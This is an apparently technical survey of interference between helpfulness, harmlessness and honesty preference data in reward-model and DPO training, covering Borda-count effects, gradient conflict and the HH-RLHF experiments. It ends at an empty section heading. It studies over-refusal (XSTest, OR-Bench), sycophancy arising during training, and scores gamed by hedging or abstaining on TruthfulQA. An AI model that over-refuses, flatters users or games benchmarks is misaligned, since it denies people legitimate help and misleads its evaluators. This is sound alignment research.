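# How helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty preference data interfere when mixed

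## Preference data, training methods and what counts as interference

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Its developers then train it further to shape how it answers people, and much of this training uses preference data. A person or another model compares two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. The prompt and the two responses, labelled chosen and rejected, form a preference pair.

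Labellers judge some preference pairs for usefulness, others for safety and others for truthfulness. A developer who wants all three qualities in one model has to use all three kinds of pairs. Researchers who study interference ask whether pairs labelled for one objective damage the model's behaviour on another. For example, pairs that favour refusal might make a model hedge on ordinary factual questions, and pairs that favour a supportive tone might lead it to agree with users who are wrong.

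### Helpful, honest and harmless

The usual names for the objectives come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021), which defines an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear and concise attempt at the task and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information, does not overstate its own abilities, and is calibrated, so it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, and takes care with consequential advice.

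Askell and colleagues expected helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to conflict, and wrote that the best behaviour "will involve a compromise between them". Some conflicts involve only one person, as when an honest answer hurts the feelings of whoever asked. Others arise between people, as when one person wants help with a bomb to use on others. Askell and colleagues thought the single-person conflicts might turn out to be superficial, because honesty and harmlessness could both reduce to what is good for that person, but this reasoning does not resolve conflicts between people.

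A labeller works with something much cruder than this theory. Here is one invented pair for each objective.

| Objective | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper? | Blot it, rinse it in cold water, then soak it with a little wool detergent. | Stains vary a lot, so it may be best to ask a professional. |
| Harmlessness | How can I read my partner's messages without her noticing? | I won't help with that, but I can help you work out how to raise your worries with her. | Wait until she is asleep, then follow these four steps. |
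| Honesty | What year did the bakery in my village open? | I don't know. A local history group might. | It opened in 1923. |

Judged by style alone, these pairs contradict each other. The direct, specific answer is preferred for the jumper but rejected for the messages and the bakery. Sending the user to someone else is rejected for the jumper but preferred for the bakery. A model trained on many such pairs could learn the intended distinctions, or it could learn a more general preference for caution or for confidence.

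Some preference labels combine goals. Askell and colleagues typically asked people to pick the response that was most helpful and honest, so a single label covered both. Researchers also define honesty differently, as Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Need an Adaptive Interpretation of Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Principles*. Some chiefly mean that a model admits what it does not know. Others include objectivity towards the user, which rules out sycophancy, or agreeing with or praising users when they should be corrected. Two datasets labelled "honesty" may therefore train quite different behaviour, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

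### From pairs to a trained model

Developers turn pairs into behaviour by two main routes, both of which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. The older route begins with a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to labels. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

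$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2), \qquad s_i = r(x,y_i)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training the reward model means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

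This loss depends only on the difference between two scores on the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the pairs do not determine how a good refusal on one prompt scores relative to a good answer on another.

Reinforcement learning follows. The policy, meaning the language model that writes the responses, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

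$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has drifted from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known optimum of the objective above, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. With $\rho(y)$ for the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of a response $y$, it reads

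$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which measures how much more strongly the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference did. Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight close to 1 for pairs the policy ranks badly wrong and close to 0 for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. This helps when training on several objectives, because helpfulness pairs gain weight in later updates if harmlessness pairs push them into the wrong order.

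In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model (RLHF) optimise the same objective. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats this equivalence as dependent on an implicit assumption that can fail, so DPO results do not necessarily carry over to RLHF. In RLHF, the older method, interference can also arise both in the reward model's scores and in the policy's later training.

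A developer with preference pairs for several objectives can train on them all in one run, which is called mixing. In sequential training, the developer finishes one objective before starting the next. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, ran DPO this way on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their second stage starts from the stage-one model and also uses it as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so training discourages drift from that model rather than from the original. In separate training, the developer trains one model per objective and combines the models afterwards, for example by adding reward scores or averaging weights.

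### A matched comparison

Suppose a model trained on a mixture turns out less helpful than hoped. That alone does not show interference, because the helpfulness pairs may have been poor or the training badly tuned. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, dealt with the same problem in image classification. They compared one training algorithm with itself, with and without the other source's data. Comparing against the best available method would confuse the effect of the data with the effect of the method. In the terms used here, the interference of harmlessness pairs with helpfulness is

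$$Q_{\text{help}}\big(A(D_{\text{help}})\big) - Q_{\text{help}}\big(A(D_{\text{help}} \cup D_{\text{harm}})\big)$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ a set of pairs and $Q_{\text{help}}$ a score for helpfulness. A positive value is interference and a negative one is positive transfer. The value belongs to one procedure and one amount of data. Wang and colleagues noted that when target data are plentiful, even a slightly different source can hurt, while a model with almost no target data has little to lose.

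Adding data to a run also adds training updates, so the two runs need careful matching. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) added 500 refusal and benign-compliance examples to each set of 5,000 task examples. Their control keeps the 500 extra examples in the batches but sets their loss to zero. It therefore makes 1,032 updates per task, the same as the runs that train on the extra examples, while the ordinary task-only run makes 936. They used supervised examples rather than preference pairs, but the control would work with either.

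Interference can also be asymmetric, with one type of data helping another that harms it. *A helps B while B hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) reports 751 fine-tuning runs on mixtures of question types, mostly drawn from one set of neuroscience papers. On a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing an average question type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 percentage points, while adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. A claim that helpfulness and harmlessness interfere should therefore specify which set of preference pairs damages which behaviour. The pattern of which types helped which was similar across five model sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, which gives some reason to think that results from small models apply to larger ones. These results are for question types, however,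 and don't show whether the effects of safety and honesty pairs would be as stable.

### Three things that look alike

Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict on a single prompt. For example, no answer to a request for bomb-making instructions can both satisfy the person asking and protect everyone else. Harmlessness training is meant to make the model less compliant on such prompts, so a helpfulness score should not count these refusals as losses.

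Learned behaviour can also spread to prompts where the objectives don't conflict. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, and the model replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request. A better-trained model could have been fully helpful without being less safe. This is the kind of loss worth looking for, because better data or training could in principle remove it. It also seems to be the main candidate for interference in the widely used HH-RLHF dataset, where Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs with flipped labels and under 1% of prompts shared between the helpfulness and harmlessness sets.

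Dilution is easy to mistake for interference. Suppose half of a set of 10,000 helpfulness pairs is replaced with harmlessness pairs. If helpfulness falls, the harmlessness pairs may have caused the drop, or the model may simply learn less from 5,000 helpfulness pairs than from 10,000. A third run on 5,000 helpfulness pairs alone separates the two explanations. If the runs use the same number of updates, the drop in helpfulness from the 10,000-pair run to the 5,000-pair run is dilution, and any further drop in the mixed run is interference.

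Many experiments fix the total amount of data and omit that third run. Siboni and Rostami held every run at 6,000 examples, so each added question type displaced some of the others, and they report each type's effect relative to an average type. The amount of data also matters. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023), which studied mathematics, coding and general instruction data, reports that quantity influenced performance more than the mixing ratio did. Mixing helped when data were scarce, and conflicts appeared when they were plentiful.

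### Measuring each objective

The standard measure for a reward model is pair accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. For policies, Bhandari and colleagues use a relative version, which counts a pair as correct if training widened the gap in favour of the chosen response compared with the base model. The base model scores 50% by construction, however good it already was, so 60% on this measure isn't comparable to 60% for a reward model. Both versions score existing text, so they don't measure what the policy would write.

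Win rate is based on the policy's own responses. A human or a model compares two policies' responses to the same prompts, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that one policy wins. The result depends on the judge, and a judge told to favour helpful answers will mark down a justified refusal.

For harmlessness, evaluators usually send the model harmful requests and report the harmful-response rate, the share of responses that a judge labels harmful. Papers also call this the attack success rate or the violation rate. This rate alone can't show whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that ignores the prompt, refuses with probability $p$ and complies otherwise has a harmful-response rate of $1-p$ and an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it declines, of $p$. At $p=1$ its harmful-response rate is a perfect zero, although it has learned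 nothing about harm. Röttger and colleagues called such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". The two rates add up to 100% for any value of $p$, so a sum below 100% shows that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report that supervised training on refusal and compliance examples lowered a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's harmful-response rate by 51.1 points but raised its over-refusal rate by 53.4 points. The sum of the two rates rose by 2.3 points, so despite the apparent gain in safety, there is little sign that the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The sum is only a rough gauge because the over-refusal prompts were deliberately hard.

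The problem persists in larger models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters, includes results for a separate safety filter. Filtering English prompts cut violations by 76% and raised false refusals by 95%, while filtering the model's responses cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by only 25%. Measuring only the harmful-response rate would miss this difference in false refusals.

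XSTest and OR-Bench test whether models refuse safe prompts. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in wording ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts, most of them minimal edits of the safe ones. Röttger and colleagues sorted the responses by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. With its original system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

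XSTest soon became too easy, and Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of it. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore automated prompt writing in *OR-Bench*. A lightly restricted model produced toxic prompts and rewrote them into safe ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This yielded 80,000 prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused, and 600 toxic prompts as a check. In their example calculation, about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could still be toxic. The share may well be higher in the hard subset, because it was selected for refusals and models should refuse toxic prompts.

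Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones, but this pattern does not hold in every study. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on paired harmful and benign instructions and found no significant correlation (−0.10), though within model families the more cautious versions tended to over-refuse more. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, ranked four large recent models in a different order by unsafe responses than by refusals. None of these results measures interference, because finished models differ in many ways at once and none serves as a matched control for another.

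A response can also avoid harm without refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe output by severity and gives credit for whatever help remains possible. A simple count of refusals and compliance misses such safe, partly helpful answers. *FalseReject* (2025) gives safe partial compliance its own category and counts it as a success on toxic prompts.

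A model can score well on honesty, as on harmlessness, by declining to answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. They therefore score informativeness as well. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

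Many later papers use multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, whose answers can often be guessed without the question. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question. It found that models scored about the same on both versions, which suggests they had not been exploiting the flaw much. But *Judging by the Cover* reports that a basic classifier can separate true from false answers in the two-answer version without the question, using six surface features of an answer, including how much it hedges. If safety pairs make a policy more cautious in tone, its TruthfulQA score could therefore rise without any gain in accuracy.

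## What the mathematics predicts when objectives share one model

Some kinds of interference follow from the loss functions. We can derive from them which response a reward model will favour when its labels disagree, and how a training step on one preference pair changes the policy's behaviour on another. These derivations rest on simplifying assumptions, several of which do not hold in real training.

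### Labels with an unstated criterion

A preference pair records which response won, but usually not which criterion decided it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. In HH-RLHF, labellers judged about half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the rest for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the whole dataset is trained without labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison.

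Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to such labels with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The Borda score of a response is the probability that it beats another candidate response drawn at random:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big]$$

Here $P$ averages over all the labels, whatever criterion lay behind each one.

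Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses: a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out the risky details, and a refusal. Helpfulness labels make up 60% of the total and rank the responses in that order. Harmlessness labels make up the other 40% and rank the partial answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

| Response | Beats the full answer | Beats the partial answer | Beats the refusal | Borda score |
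|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Partial answer | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The partial answer wins, although 60% of labels prefer the full answer to it. The full answer beats each of the others in pairwise comparisons, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select such an option. With these two rankings, the full answer needs more than two-thirds of the labels to win. A developer might be quite happy with the partial answer, but the loss function determined that result, and the developer may not know there was a choice to make.

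Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to every score is zero, which implies

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\big]$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Solving these equations for the example, with the full answer's reward set to 0, gives rewards of about 0.31 for the partial answer and −1.24 for the refusal. The fitted model predicts that the partial answer beats the full one 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. No three rewards can reproduce all three percentages, and the best overall fit reverses the preference between these two answers.

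*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, with enough data, DPO's ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also orders responses by Borda count. Training would raise the partial answer's probability by the largest factor relative to the reference model, but the full answer could still be the most likely response if the reference model strongly favoured it.

The outcome also depends on which responses the labellers compare. In the example, each response is equally common. With the same labeller preferences, the full answer would win if refusals made up less than 20% of the candidates, and the partial answer would win if they made up more. This calculation counts a comparison between two copies of the same response as a tie. Reworded copies of one refusal count as separate candidates, so a dataset with many similar refusals could change whether the full or partial answer ranks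 higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, and a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours.

Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. A labeller who slightly prefers a fuller answer and one who thinks that answer could get someone killed each contribute one label. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. They also checked the Borda theorem on synthetic data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, and those above had an equal chance of being worth double their number or nothing. Each option's average value therefore equals its number, but option 0.7 has a Borda score of 0.8 and option 0.9 only 0.5. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda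 count. A reward model trained on mixed criteria should likewise give lower scores to responses that do very well on one criterion and very badly on another, which favours cautious middle options.

Halpern and colleagues point out that training follows a different rule if several people label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict. It then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, which puts the full answer first. This method requires labels under both criteria for the same pair, which datasets with separate helpfulness and harmlessness prompts don't have. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work showing that a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can also respect majorities.

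The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score each response to each prompt independently, so labels on one prompt don't affect scores on any other. Taken literally, it therefore predicts almost no interference in HH-RLHF, whose two halves share hardly any prompts. Real reward models compute every score with the same network, so labels on one prompt can affect scores on another. This can break even very weak guarantees. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a fitted linear reward model can rank one response above another even when every labeller prefers the second. The proof constructs such cases but doesn't establish how common they are.

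### How a step on one pair affects another

For DPO, the effect of shared parameters is easy to write down. Let $h_a$ be the log ratio of the chosen response in pair $a$ minus that of the rejected one, so that the margin is $\beta h_a$ and the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h_a)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $h_a$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_a)$. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

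$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_a)\,\nabla h_a$$

For a different pair $b$, a small change in the parameters changes $h_b$ by roughly $\nabla h_b \cdot \Delta\theta$. Substituting gives

$$\Delta h_b \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_a)\,\langle \nabla h_a, \nabla h_b\rangle$$

Everything before the inner product is positive, so the step helps pair $b$ when the inner product is positive and hurts it when the inner product is negative, which is called gradient conflict.

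The two pairs need not share a prompt or even a word. Each gradient lists how sensitive $h$ is to every parameter in the network, and the inner product will usually be nonzero if both pairs depend on some of the same parameters. Because the reference model is frozen, each gradient is the difference between a chosen and a rejected part, $\nabla h = g_w - g_l$, and the inner product has four terms:

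$$\langle g_w^a, g_w^b\rangle + \langle g_l^a, g_l^b\rangle - \langle g_w^a, g_l^b\rangle - \langle g_l^a, g_w^b\rangle$$

In the earlier table of invented pairs, the chosen response about reading a partner's messages was a refusal, and the rejected response about the wine stain referred the user to a professional. If the network produces both kinds of deflection in a similar way, the third term is large, and training on the refusal also makes the unhelpful reply about the wine stain more likely.

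A toy policy with two parameters shows how compatible preference pairs can interfere. Let $u$ be general caution and $v$ extra caution on harmful prompts, so the log-odds of a cautious response over a direct one are $u$ on harmless prompts and $u+v$ on harmful ones. A harmlessness pair has $h_a = u+v$ and a helpfulness pair has $h_b = -u$, so the inner product of their gradients is −1. Starting from zero with $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, one step on the harmlessness pair raises both parameters by 0.05, which improves $h_a$ by 0.10 and worsens $h_b$ by 0.05. However, $u=-1$ and $v=2$ satisfies both pairs. Training on harmlessness pairs alone raises $u$ and $v$ equally and never reaches that solution, while training on both kinds pushes $u$ down and $v$ up. Over-refusal on questions that only sound dangerous could arise this way, in which case suitable helpfulness pairs would remedy it.

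*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies similar reasoning to over-refusal. It builds on *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), which studied how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. Training a model to refuse one prompt changes its predictions on another through a matrix that measures how similar the two prompts' gradients are. The analysis tracks only the first token of the response, because earlier research found that this token largely determines whether the model refuses.

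The inner product is the same in both directions, so at a given set of parameters the first-order formula allows two objectives to help each other or harm each other, but doesn't allow one to help the other while being harmed by it. Siboni and Rostami found this mixed pattern in three of 28 pairings of question types on a Qwen model and four of 28 on a Mistral model. They measured accuracy after full runs of supervised training, which a single-step formula for DPO doesn't cover, but their result suggests that gradient angles alone won't predict every outcome.

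The formula also contains $\beta$. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that this factor directly scales the gradient, and reports larger gradients with larger $\beta$ when training on HelpSteer3. At the start of training with plain gradient descent, halving $\beta$ halves the damage from one step without making the objectives any more compatible. Interference results obtained with different values of $\beta$ are therefore hard to compare. Most developers also use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update for each parameter separately. This gives the terms of the inner product different weights and can change its sign.

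### What a zero inner product leaves open

If the inner product is zero, the step on pair $a$ has no first-order effect on pair $b$. The second-order term, $\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top \nabla^2 h_b\,\Delta\theta$, depends on curvature and can still be negative. It shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so it is tiny for one small step but may matter over a long run. The inner product may also become nonzero after the step, because the parameters have changed.

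Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, split the damage to an earlier skill exactly into a gradient term and a curvature term. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 59.9 during the question-answering stage, although the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed nearly orthogonal when the team trained on all four subjects together. That overall figure hid consistent conflict in some parts of the network and consistent agreement in others. The mathematics loss curved four to seven times more sharply along the changes they suspected of causing the damage than along comparable random directions. This fits an explanation based on curvature but doesn't rule out others. Bhandari and colleagues also report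 cross-effects in sequential DPO despite nearly orthogonal gradients.

A stable $h_b$ can also be misleading because it measures only the gap between two responses. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that DPO often raises or lowers the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses together. To first order, a step on a pair lowers the probability of that pair's chosen response whenever $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which can happen when the two responses are similar. A helpfulness pair could therefore keep its margin while both responses become less likely and the policy generates other responses instead.

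### The same question for combined rewards

When a developer adds several rewards together and trains with reinforcement learning, a covariance plays the part of the inner product. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that a small update towards a combined score $s$ changes the average reward for objective $m$ by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r_m] \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_y(r_m, s)\big]$$

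where the covariance runs over the responses that the policy currently writes to prompt $x$. An objective improves if the responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on it. For a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, the covariance for helpfulness is

$$\lambda_{\text{help}}\text{Var}(r_{\text{help}}) + \lambda_{\text{harm}}\text{Cov}(r_{\text{help}}, r_{\text{harm}})$$

Helpfulness falls on a prompt if the second term is negative and outweighs the first. On a harmless question, every reasonable response should get about the same harmlessness reward, so the second term should be close to zero. It may not be if the harmlessness reward model has learned to favour refusals even on harmless questions. Auditing reward models on such questions could therefore reveal this problem before any policy training.

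This law treats the responses to each prompt as separately adjustable, so, like the Borda theorem, it leaves out any effects that spread between prompts through shared parameters.

### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

When a model becomes more harmless but less helpful, the loss of helpfulness may be unavoidable, or a better model might have kept both qualities. Pareto dominance distinguishes these cases. One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable models that no other achievable model dominates. Moving from one point on the front to another always lowers the score on at least one objective, while a model off the front could be improved on at least one objective without lowering its score on any other.

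Developers often balance helpfulness and harmlessness by maximising a weighted sum, $w\,Q_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{harm}}$. Mixing preference data works similarly. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is safety data, the average training loss is $\alpha L_{\text{harm}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{help}}$, so $\alpha$ acts as a weight on harmlessness.

Suppose only three models are achievable:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
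|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 40 |
| Y | 60 | 60 |
| Z | 40 | 90 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front. But X has a higher weighted sum than Y whenever $w$ is above 0.4, and Z has a higher one than Y whenever $w$ is below 0.6, so no weight selects Y. If Y scored 70 on both objectives, it would have the highest weighted sum for every weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

Maximising a weighted sum picks the point that a straight line touches first as it moves in from the high-scoring side. It never picks Y, because Y lies in a dent behind the line joining X and Z. A front with such dents is called non-convex. *ParetoHqD* (2025) raises this problem for language models and notes that when a front curves inwards throughout, only its two endpoints maximise a weighted sum. A developer who varied the weight on such a front would see the model jump from one extreme to the other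 and might wrongly conclude that no intermediate trade-off is possible.

Other rules do select Y. One rule maximises helpfulness among models that score at least 55 on harmlessness. Another, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which *SURF* (2026) lists among the standard alternatives, minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With equal weights and an ideal of 90 on both objectives, the largest shortfall is 30 points for Y and 50 for both X and Z.

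It isn't clear how much this limit matters in practice. A system that sent each prompt to X or Z at random would average 65 on both objectives and dominate Y. If such mixtures are allowed, the front has no dents and every point on it maximises some weighted sum, although points along a straight stretch tie for the same maximum. Lu and Jiang caution that existing guarantees of this kind rely on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability. A single network of limited size may also be unable to reproduce the mixture. In a bias-reduction experiment on census data, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) found that weighted sums gave a front similar to that of a method without the limitation, though they needed more settings to cover it. This is weak evidence about language models, but it suggests that the weighted sum isn't necessarily the cause of a poor trade-off curve.

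### Adding up many steps

Predicting a whole training run would require adding up the first-order effects of thousands of steps, with new gradients at each one, and then the curvature terms. The weight $\sigma(-\beta h_a)$ also changes during training. In mixed training, its growth helps repair damaged helpfulness pairs. Sequential training lacks this repair because those pairs are no longer in the data once the harmlessness stage begins. Earlier researchers had also observed that running DPO for too long makes even the desired responses less likely, and Ren and Sutherland offered an explanation based on how the effects of individual updates accumulate.

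Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested whether per-step effects can be added up. They used an equation from evolutionary biology, in which the change in a trait's average level equals its covariance with the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. The equation is exact for any trait that can be determined from the response. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. Over 100 updates, the summed covariances closely matched the measured rise in sycophancy. However, the calculation needs the model's probabilities after each update, so it can account for a change only after it has happened.

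Even the sign of the total effect can depend on the model. Lu and Jiang trained models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity using nine established ways of combining rewards. On Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, eight methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the model failed to learn under the ninth. On Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, using the same procedure, seven methods improved all three objectives, and only the plain weighted sum reduced accuracy.

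## Reward models trained on separate and combined data

Reward models are useful for studying interference because researchers can compare their scores with human labels before any policy training begins. Much of the evidence comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built at Anthropic and describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that large reward models could learn from both the helpfulness and harmlessness data with a modest loss in performance. A 2026 study of much smaller models found heavy losses from combining the same data.

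### How Anthropic collected the pairs

Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible replies at each turn. On the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or help with work and picked the more helpful and honest reply. On the harmlessness task, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Training treats the less harmful reply in each red-team pair as the chosen response.

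Each conversation continued from the reply the worker picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve, while red-team conversations, where workers picked the more harmful reply, tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues chose this design because they wanted red-teamers to explore the models' weaknesses fully, and because some workers found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply. But it left the dataset with few examples of a good response to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted models to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what was wrong with a request and perhaps talking the person out of it. The red-team pairs mostly show what to avoid, and a model can avoid it by simply refusing.

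The first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness pairs and 42,000 red-team pairs. Later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness pairs and only 2,000 red-team pairs, so helpfulness pairs make up nearly three-quarters of the total. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe HH-RLHF as evenly split, which fits only the first round.

The labels are noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample. Workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with links that did not work, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the reward model reached 86% accuracy, but in three notably confident errors it scored a polished, misleading answer higher than an admission of ignorance. One of these answers, a detailed explanation of US presidential elections, gave the wrong number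 of electors. Helpfulness pairs may therefore train a reward model to penalise abstention. Bai and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that researchers wrote the election answer by hand, while the reward model had trained only on replies written by models.

### Mixing proportions and loss weights

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They held the total at 42,000 pairs and varied the share of red-team pairs from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, with helpfulness pairs making up the rest. Models trained on only one kind of pair scored far below 50% on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so these models had learned preferences that were wrong for the other kind, which dilution can't explain. This is presumably because helpfulness pairs favour engaging with a request and red-team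 pairs favour avoiding it.

Models trained on mixtures did well on both tests, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models. However, the total number of pairs was fixed, so adding pairs of one kind meant removing pairs of the other, and some of the variation in accuracy comes from this dilution. Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping all the pairs and changing only $\lambda$, the weight on the harmlessness loss relative to the helpfulness loss. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one, which is better evidence that interference shrinks with size. Mean accuracy over the two kinds of pairs was higher with $\lambda$ at 2 or 3 than at 1, as would be expected when helpfulness pairs outnumber harmlessness pairs.

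Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both sets may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models do this better. In the toy policy described earlier, a separate parameter for harmful prompts resolved the conflict in the same way. As indirect evidence, Bai and colleagues found that the distance between a prompt's internal activations and those of typical helpfulness prompts distinguished red-team prompts more reliably in larger models. This shows that larger models represent the distinction more clearly, but not that their reward scores depend on it.

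Mixing preference data does not always make a reward model worse. Bai and colleagues also combined their data with human preferences between summaries, and large reward models trained on the mix did as well on each task as models trained on that task's data alone. Helpfulness and harmlessness seem to conflict because labellers preferred different kinds of reply for each.

### The tension during reinforcement learning

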